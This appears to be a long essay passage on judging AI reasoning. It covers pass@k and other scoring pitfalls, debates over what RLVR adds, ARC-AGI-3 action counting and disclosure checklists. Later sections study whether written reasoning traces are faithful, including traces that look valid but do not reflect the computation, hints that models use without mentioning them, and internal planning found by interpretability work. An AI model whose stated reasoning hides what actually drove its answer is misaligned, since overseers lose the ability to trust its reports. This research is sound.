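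Floridi and colleagues expect models to fail when a problem departs from familiar patterns, and they mention unreliable mathematics as a weakness. The remark about mathematics described the systems of 2025 and is now out of date, but changing the pattern is still a good test. One could tell the model that the car's headlights are bright and that the starter turns the engine at its normal speed. Neither a weak battery nor thick oil fits those facts, so a solver that is comparing explanations should turn to the fuel or the spark plugs. One that is repeating the usual answer will keep blaming the battery. A mechanic who has recently replaced many batteries might make the same mistake.

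## Counting attempts when scoring AI systems

A model can solve a problem by trial and error if it makes enough attempts, but AI test scores are often reported without the number of attempts. When a company reports that its model solved 80 per cent of a set of problems, the model may have answered each problem once, or it may have answered each one a hundred times while somebody picked out the right answers afterwards. Anyone who wants to use the score as evidence of reasoning has to know how many answers the model produced, who or what chose among them, and whether the chooser already knew the right one.

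### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose a model gets a problem right 30 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The rest of its answers are spread over many other wrong ones. It answers the problem 100 times, starting afresh each time.

| Score | What counts as success | Chance of success here |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single answer is right | 30% |
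| pass@100 | At least one of the 100 answers is right | Almost 100% |
| Majority vote | The most common of the 100 answers is right | About 10% |
| Best-of-100 | The one answer that a separate checker picks is right | 30% if the checker picks at random, almost 100% if it always recognises a right answer |

Pass@100 uses the answer key to pick out a correct answer from a hundred attempts. Someone without the key gains little from having correct answers among the hundred, unless the problem comes with a quick and reliable test. A programmer can run the same tests on a hundred programs, and a mathematician can run a hundred formal proofs through a proof checker, so for them best-of-100 is as good as pass@100. Majority vote requires neither a key nor a checker, but here it does worse than a single answer because the tempting mistake usually gets the most votes.

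If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each try has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. This calculation doesn't apply to a solver that learns from its failures, because its chance of success changes from one try to the next.

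Nobody knows *p* exactly. Estimating it from a limited number of answers and putting the estimate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Researchers therefore usually draw *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* right ones, and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no right one. If two answers out of ten are right and *k* is 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 78 per cent. The simple formula with *p* = 0.2 would give 67 per cent. Over many repetitions, the second method gives the true pass@*k* on average. But when *k* equals *n*, its result for each problem can only be 0 or 1, which makes the far end of a published curve less reliable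 than the rest.

### Guessing the answer

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, is a popular test for AI systems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right 0.1 per cent of the time. With 128 tries per problem, it gets at least one right answer on 12 per cent of the problems, and with 1,024 tries on

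1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64 per cent.

A year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems, so the program would "solve" about 19 of them without reading any.

Language models don't guess uniformly, and a little knowledge makes guessing far more effective. Suppose a model works out only that the answer is a multiple of 9, which leaves 112 candidates. That is about 3 bits on the measure of selectivity used for Cleo, but 1,024 random guesses among those candidates will include the right answer 99.99 per cent of the time. A model can also do worse than the random program if it keeps returning to the same wrong number. Subtracting 64 points from a score therefore doesn't correct for guessing, and it is better to read the working or use problems whose answers are hard to guess.

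A large *k* causes another problem besides guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success. With 1,024 tries, a problem that the model solves once in 1,500 attempts counts as about half solved. The paper proposes another measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that the model solves at or above a chosen success rate τ. A judge can then compare the share solved at least half the time with the share solved at least one time in a hundred.

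### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

These details matter because researchers have used pass@*k* to study what reinforcement learning does to a base model. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model for correct final answers. The trained model scores higher, which may be because it has learned to reason in new ways or only because it produces more often what the base model already produced occasionally.

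Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six problem sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to AIME. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already had some training in following instructions. Both models in each comparison received the same prompt.

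With one try per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, in one case by nearly 30 per cent. As *k*, the number of tries, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

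The lines can cross if, for example, a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem, and training raises this to 90 per cent on six problems out of ten but reduces it to zero on the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 60% |

Most users would prefer the trained model, since few people want to read a hundred answers. But it no longer solves four problems that the base model could solve given many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss of this kind, and derives a limit on how many times two pass@k curves can cross.

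Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes right answers more likely without adding fundamentally new reasoning. The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's written solutions, though this check used only two AIME problems. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, instead raised the whole curve.

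The researchers knew that lucky guesses might explain the base models' success, so they read the working on the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On the school arithmetic set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. This is good evidence that the base models did more than guess, but the AIME sample is tiny, and guessing helps most on AIME.

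### Requiring sound working

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, attribute the whole difference to the measure. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct. The calculation is the same as for pass@*k*, except that *c* now excludes correct answers with faulty reasoning.

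They tested a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters and a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier sets, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries, and none on Minerva.

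There were far too many solutions for people to read, so another language model judged them. It had only 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the models that wrote the solutions. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the judgments, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

The judge's errors also accumulate over many tries. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad solutions. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. Such errors would help the base model, so they can't easily explain why the trained model came out ahead. A judge that was too strict about the base model's writing could explain it, and Yue and colleagues mention that base models often produce badly formatted answers. Even a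 sound chain of thought may not be how the model reached its answer.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the model's attempts use sound working, which leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time, while unsound working does so 10 per cent of the time. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 more than that and unsound ones 0.16 less, so training makes sound attempts more common even though nobody checks the working. The argument is convincing, but it assumes that some attempts are sound before training. Yue and colleagues could accept all of it, because it doesn't show that training produces reasoning that the base model lacked.

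Lucky guesses also explain the base models' lead outside AIME poorly. A guessed program has almost no chance of passing a whole set of tests, and many Minerva answers are hard to guess because they are not simple whole numbers. Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their result weakens the evidence from AIME much more than the evidence from programming.

### Problems that the base model never solved

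Another approach is to start with problems that the base model can't solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) searched a pool of 53,682 school-level competition problems and kept 181 that at least one of their open models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, failed to solve in 1,024 tries. They used stronger models to confirm that the answers were right. Most problems with easily guessed answers would have dropped out, because some of the 1,024 tries would have guessed correctly.

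They then gave trained models 1,024 tries at the problems that their own base models had failed.

| Kind of training | Models | Share of the failed problems that they solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | 5 to 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 21% |
| Distillation from a stronger model, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 2 | 59 and 66% |

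The comparison isn't entirely fair, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues say, because the distilled models came from different base models and had different training. It still shows that small models can learn to solve many of these problems when they see good solutions. The figures for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because a model that fails 1,024 times may still be able to solve the problem. If its true success rate is one in 2,000, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024 attempts. The base models might therefore have solved some of the problems on a second run.

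Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, with eight tries per problem. The starting models had already learned from the long written solutions of stronger models. Yang counted the problems that only the trained model solved and subtracted those that only the starting model solved. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any problem set.

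Yang also examined 121 physics cases in which the trained model succeeded and the starting model finished all eight tries but got every one wrong. With 56 more tries, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference did not recur when Yang generated the answers again, and nine resulted from how the models had written the answer. Only three reflected a real difference in physics.

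Most of the improvement had other causes. Every test limits how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. When the limit was tight, 82 per cent of the change in score came from a change in how often the models finished in time. On one selection of problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80. When the limit was generous, the trained models' advantage was mainly that they were more reliable on problems both could already solve.

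Other work from 2026 disagrees about whether the limit is permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR gets stuck because, when the model never solves a problem during training, there is no successful attempt to reward. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems where it most needs to improve. The paper argues that a better-chosen sequence of problems can get past this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that concentrating on its likeliest solution helps the model on easy problems, but that it needs variety on problems at the edge of its ability.

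*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's. In contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the models' answers but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

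The two sides now agree that RLVR makes models more reliable, that distillation can teach them new things, and that ordinary RLVR enables small models to solve few problems they couldn't solve before. They still disagree about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability, and about whether better training would remove this limit on new problems.

The claim that a solution was "already in" the base model also means less as solutions get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, and training raises that rate to 99 per cent.

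| Steps in the solution | Base model, one try | Base model, 1,024 tries | Trained model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | Practically zero | 37% |

Training has only made existing steps more likely and in that sense has added nothing, but nobody could draw enough samples from the base model to solve the hundred-step problem. The experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with fairly short solutions, so their results may not apply to the much larger systems of late 2026.

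### Counting moves against human players

Pass@*k* does not penalize extra attempts. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it does any particular task. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

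Memorised answers don't help much with ARC puzzles, because every puzzle is different, but brute-force trial did help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force program search. The search combines ready-made operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, into short programs and keeps those that fit all the examples. With a hundred operations, there are a hundred million four-step programs. People wrote the operations by hand, so they deserve some of the credit, as the programmer did in the eight queens puzzle.

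Program search has since become more selective. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that uses pattern-matching rules to guide an evolutionary search. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. A search can therefore try many candidates and still cost very little, so calling it "efficient" means little unless we say which resource we are counting.

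ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, counts actions. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they are harder to pass by luck. The designers also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that this didn't get them past the introductory level.

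This scoring penalises blind trial in the game, but it counts only actions that affect the game, so the system can reason, use tools and reject a thousand plans internally without losing a point. It can score well as what Dennett called a Popperian creature, which tries out actions in its head first. A high score is good evidence that the system built a useful model of the game from few observations, but it doesn't measure how many plans the system considered before each move.

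The human standard also depends on how the designers counted. Ten people tried each game, and the designers accepted it if at least two people finished every level. Their claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some of the people who tried each game solved it, which is closer to pass@10 than to pass@1. The designers based the standard for the number of actions on a middling performer among those who completed the level.

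When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the best system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, but it still did badly at the benchmark's games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records instead of losing them. A solver that forgets its failed attempts wastes actions repeating them, so the low score was partly a result of the test's memory settings.

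In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how large this effect can be. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored up to 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and up to 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In the standard setup, raising the model's thinking effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent and cut the cost of the test from $48,090 to $26,098, because it needed fewer moves.

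In the newest results, released on 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with the more favourable setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In a separate competition for systems that can run offline, the winner scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading offline systems, which tests its guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and records the guesses it has ruled out. This is generate-and-test, but the system uses its failures much as Cleo did.

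A system may need few actions partly because it has practised on similar tasks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of ARC, the model's reasoning used the correct code linking numbers to colours, although the prompt had neither given the code nor mentioned ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. Software designed by people can also raise a score. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent inside software that researchers had designed for this kind of game. On a game that those researchers hadn't seen, it scored zero with or without the software.

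### What a contest allows

In July 2025, when AI companies were announcing gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that such scores depend heavily on the format. At the real contest, each country sends six students, who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems. Tao imagined giving them several days, letting them use computers and reference books, or letting the team leader rewrite the questions and offer hints. The six could also work together, or the leader could submit only their best solution. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Under some of these rules, students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold.

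Even submitting only the best of several solutions can raise a team's score considerably. If six students each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, and their leader can recognise a correct solution, the team's chance is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. Quiet withdrawal is harder to detect because a team's entire attempt at a contest goes unreported. If twenty teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of gold and only the winners announce their results, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will announce a gold medal.

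All of these formats are legitimate. A company that wants a theorem proved may be happy to run a thousand attempts and keep one. But Tao argues that results under different rules are not comparable, whether between two AI systems or between an AI system and a student.

Automatic marking can distort a score as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some marking programs read only the first answer in a solution, so they failed a model that wrote 20 and then corrected it to 25. Others rejected "5, 3, 4" because the answer key had "3, 4, 5".

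### What a report should disclose

1. How many attempts the system made at each problem, including abandoned runs, and whether later attempts could draw on earlier ones.
2. Who or what chose the final answer, and whether they had the answer key.
3. The score at pass@1 and at several larger values of *k*, along with how often random guessing would succeed.
4. The limits on time, tokens and actions, and how often the system ran out.
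5. What tools, memory, hints and specially written software the system had, and whether its designers had seen similar problems.
6. What is known about similar problems in the training data.
7. How the marking worked, and whether anyone checked the reasoning as well as the answer.
8. For comparisons with people, who they were, how many took part and what rules they followed.

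## Reading an AI system's written reasoning and internal activity

Checking a model's written reasoning as well as its answer is worthwhile only if the reasoning helped produce the answer. Scores that require correct reasoning are based on the assumption that it did. But a language model might guess an answer and then write a neat derivation for it, much as a student can.

Nwadike and colleagues still think the written record, or trace, is the best thing to judge, for two reasons. First, outsiders usually can't examine the internal activity of the strongest models because the companies don't share it. The researchers compare this with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who reasoned as well as ever after he lost his speech, although nobody could have followed his reasoning without the device that spoke for him. Second, a model can't solve some problems without writing things down.

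### Why a model needs to write

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. This limits how many steps it can do in sequence. For example, a puzzle might have a row of numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, until one contains a coin. If each layer could open only one box, a fifty-layer network would fail whenever the coin was in the sixtieth box to be opened. Real networks can take shortcuts because a layer can work on many boxes at once. But under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, no fixed number of layers is enough for puzzles of every size.

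The model can get round this limit by writing down the number it finds, reading it back on the next pass, opening the box with that number, and stopping when it reaches the coin. Its next step and its stopping point then depend on what it has found so far, as Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning requires. They cite a proof that an idealised model with room for enough written steps can carry out any calculation a computer can do in that many steps. They expect less from designs that loop internally, because designers usually cap the number of loops to keep the system fast.

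This is a good argument that long calculations have to pass through the text or some other store. It doesn't show that a particular text contains the calculation, or apply to short problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had been identifying the state and then its capital without writing out either step.

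Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to check whether a reasoning trace is *faithful* and whether it is *valid*. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Researchers can test this by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes to match. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion.

Written reasoning can be faithful without being valid. If Ben writes that half of 136 is 63 and therefore answers 63, his working shows how he reached his answer, but the arithmetic is wrong. Reasoning can also be valid but unfaithful, as when Dev remembers the answer and copies out someone else's correct derivation.

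### Records from the wrong maze

Natural language is hard to check automatically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on mazes, where a program could check every line. The models learned from the records of a search method called A\*, which scores each square it can reach by adding the number of steps taken so far to the distance left if there were no walls. A square seven steps from the start and five from the goal scores 12. A\* always explores the lowest-scoring square next, and its record lists every square it considers and every square it has finished with.

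The researchers trained one model on half a million mazes, each paired only with its correct path. For a second model, the training data also included the A\* record for each maze, placed before the path. For a third, the record came from a different maze, but the path was still correct. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each model solved.

| Text before the path in training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
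|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The right record | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| A record from another maze | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The third model never wrote a valid record. Its output showed squares being considered and set aside in an orderly way, but the listed search did not fit the maze. A written list of discarded candidates therefore does not prove that a solver discarded them on the way to its answer.

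It is unclear why irrelevant text helps so much. The extra tokens may give the model more passes to calculate in. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that a model learns to add whatever text makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. Consistency seems to matter, because accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the records and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them.

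The second model is better evidence for written reasoning than Valmeekam and colleagues allow. Of its correct solutions to a familiar kind of maze, 97.7 per cent had valid records, even though a single bad line made a record invalid. In a separate experiment, they tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. It solved only 16.2 per cent of the hardest group, and 51.8 per cent of those solutions had valid records. It would be unlikely to write thousands of tokens without an error in half of its successes if it had learned only the style of A\* and not the underlying method, as they conclude.

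The experiments also measured whether the records were valid, but this doesn't show whether they were faithful, because a model can ignore a perfect record or rely on a flawed one. Testing faithfulness would require changing a line partway through a record and seeing how the model continued. So the experiments show that text can help without being meaningful, but not that meaningful text has no effect.

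The results of reinforcement learning are more worrying. One model had learned from correct records of mazes with many loops. When the researchers rewarded it for correct paths, its success on such mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Wen and colleagues had argued that rewarding right answers makes sound working more common. That holds only if sound working makes a right answer more likely, which may not have been true in these mazes. A model trained on mazes without loops, however, kept writing valid records under reinforcement learning.

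Length is also a poor sign of effort. How much these models wrote had almost no linear correlation with how much searching A\* needed. On grids with no walls between start and goal, one model often wrote until it ran out of space.

Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for larger, pretrained models on question answering, where training on incorrect steps even worked better than training on correct ones. They also found that people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They advise people to stop reading traces as thoughts and check the answer instead. This advice suits someone who only needs a correct answer, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to know how the model found it.

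### When the text does the work

An equation-solving experiment had a very different result. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems such as

−4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122.

One copy learned to write each operation and the resulting equation. For instance, after subtracting 10 from both sides, it would write −4(2*x* + 13) = −132. Another copy wrote only the operations, so it had to keep track of the equation internally. A third wrote only the answer.

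| What the model writes | Correct answers | Correct answers that follow wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and the resulting equations | 97.3% | None |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| The answer only | 56.4% | – |

Writing only the operations was barely better than writing nothing. The researchers call this pattern recognition, because the model seems to get its answer from the whole problem at once rather than from the previous step. They see it as one end of a spectrum, with step-by-step reasoning at the other. A model that reasons step by step only has to learn how to get from one equation to the next, and can then chain these steps to solve problems longer than any in its training.

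They also ran the kind of test that Nwadike and colleagues recommend, giving models a correct partial derivation followed by an equation from a different problem. The model that wrote every equation tended to drop the original problem and solve the new one, which shows that it was relying on the written text. Models that wrote equations less often were less likely to switch problems.

A model that relies on its written working gets more answers wrong when that working is damaged. In another test, the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the operations at random. This left the correct answer the same, because a solver can always undo a pointless step. The model that wrote every equation got 190 answers right, and the one that wrote only operations got 428. The second model's robustness, normally a strength, is a warning sign here, because an answer that survives so much damage to the working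 probably didn't come from it. The exception is a model that notices the damage and repairs it in writing. In one example, the first model found that 5 had been added to both sides and subtracted it again.

Writing more text is not enough by itself to make a model's answers accurate. In a second task, models answered questions about who had seen an object being moved. Models that wrote down after every event where everything was and what each person believed were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for models that retold the story at nearly the same length but noted only what each event changed.

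Larger models that had no special training for these tasks also rely on what they have just written. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B see only the question and the latest 70 tokens it had written while it solved school arithmetic problems. It still reached three-quarters of its usual accuracy, as it did on competition mathematics with 400 tokens. When it saw the same number of earlier tokens picked at random, its accuracy fell to zero on the arithmetic and to 2 per cent of its usual level on the mathematics. This comparison is a little unfair, because scattered tokens may simply have stopped the model from writing coherently. But the accuracy it kept with only recent tokens is hard to explain if the written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer.

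The maze and equation experiments are consistent with each other. Both kinds of training raised accuracy, but only one made the model depend on the meaning of what it wrote. A judge therefore has to test the particular system rather than assume that traces in general are faithful or unfaithful.

### Influences that go unmentioned

A trace can contain good steps and still leave out where they came from. To test this, researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes such a study, in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

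The second figure is less damning than it looks, because a helpful hint points to an answer that the model might have found anyway. Leaving the hint out is misleading only if it made a difference. Nwadike and colleagues cite another defence, by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many of these tests confuse being faithful with mentioning everything. A hint can influence the written steps, and those steps can then lead to the answer, even if the model never mentions the hint. Similarly, Ben's derivation is no less real if he leaves out the textbook that gave him the idea. This is a fair defence of the steps, but a judge who asks where the candidates came from still needs to know about the hint or the textbook.

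### Rhymes chosen in advance

Looking inside a model can reveal candidates that it never writes down. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line that ended in "rabbit". It could have improvised and looked for a rhyme only when it got to the last word. Instead, the researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a concept.)

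Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* how the researchers then tested whether these features affected the line. They suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", at one position in the text after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the earlier words of the line also changed, so that the line led naturally to "habit".

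So the model had at least two candidates, used one and left no sign of the other in its text. The sound of the first line helped produce them, so the generator was not blind. But the experiment doesn't show that the model tested them. It may have used "rabbit" because it compared the two words and found that "rabbit" suited the carrot, or only because the feature for "rabbit" was stronger. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

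Later studies of other models separate three questions that the Claude result combined. The first is whether researchers can read the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui did this at the line break in three model families, and more easily in larger models.

The second question is whether the model uses that information, since information can be readable from a model's activity without affecting its output. Ma and Rui changed the activity at the line break and found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information there. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activity at the last word of the first line altered the rhyme in every model tested, while changing it at the line break did so only in some.

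Jacopin looked for the Claude result in four small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and couldn't reproduce it. Adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin doesn't treat this as a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the tools might have missed a plan stored in an unfamiliar form.

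The third is whether the model chooses earlier words to prepare for the word it has planned. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if the same internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". Some models pass this simple test, but on couplets even large models seldom plan far ahead.

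*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model builds a line of verse around a planned rhyme. The researchers altered the rhyme features of Qwen-3 models, and the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. They then removed the alteration, kept the words the altered model had written before the rhyme, and let the model finish the line. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. If the model had built the line around the new rhyme, those words should have led to that rhyme more often.

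### Changing an answer without writing

Rhymes show that a model can hold candidates internally, but not that it can reject one because it is wrong. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for this kind of rejection in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same few layers before it writes anything. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of these rounds, so the researchers could stop it after any round and read the answer it would have given.

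Cui and Ye wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and ran every question for thirty rounds with the options in 25 different orders. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model clearly favored no option at first, then settled on "fish", and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three rounds, and another then led for at least three rounds and was still ahead at the end.

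Reversals happened in 32 per cent of cases. The model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72 per cent of reversals, the second closest in 22 per cent and the least similar in 6 per cent. It moved to the correct answer in 52 per cent of reversals. If it had switched at random, it would have abandoned each of the three wrong options in a third of reversals and moved to the correct answer in a third. A third is a fairer baseline for the 72 per cent than the 25 per cent Cui and Ye use, because their three figures cover only wrong options. Both differences suggest directed correction, in which the model replaces a superficial match with something better.

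Cases with a reversal were also 34 per cent more accurate than the others. If 52 per cent of reversals ended at the correct answer, a difference of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The 34 per cent must therefore be a relative difference, which means the other cases were right about 39 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the reversals ended at a wrong answer.

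The 72 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can abandon an answer only if that answer was leading, and the closest match probably leads most often in the early rounds. We would need to know how often the closest match led when the model did not switch answers. If it led just as often then, the figure reflects which answer tends to lead early and is no evidence of which answers the model tends to reject.

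The reversals may not involve a test either. A quick association might favour "fish" from the start, while the relevant fact takes more rounds to have its effect and then outweighs the association, without anything in the model checking "fish" and finding it wrong. To distinguish this from a test, researchers could alter the activity for the leading answer partway through and see whether the correction still happens.

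Cui and Ye have some evidence that the process responds to the problem. The model's beliefs kept changing for 54 per cent more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When the correct answer was removed, the model stayed uncertain to the end. But half of what Nwadike and colleagues require is that the model choose when to stop, and the experimenters ran all thirty rounds every time. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined the same model on arithmetic and found little sign of structured internal steps. The model also did much better on school arithmetic problems when it could write out its working. Its internal loop may be able to choose among four given options but not carry out a chain of calculations.

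### What a judge can infer

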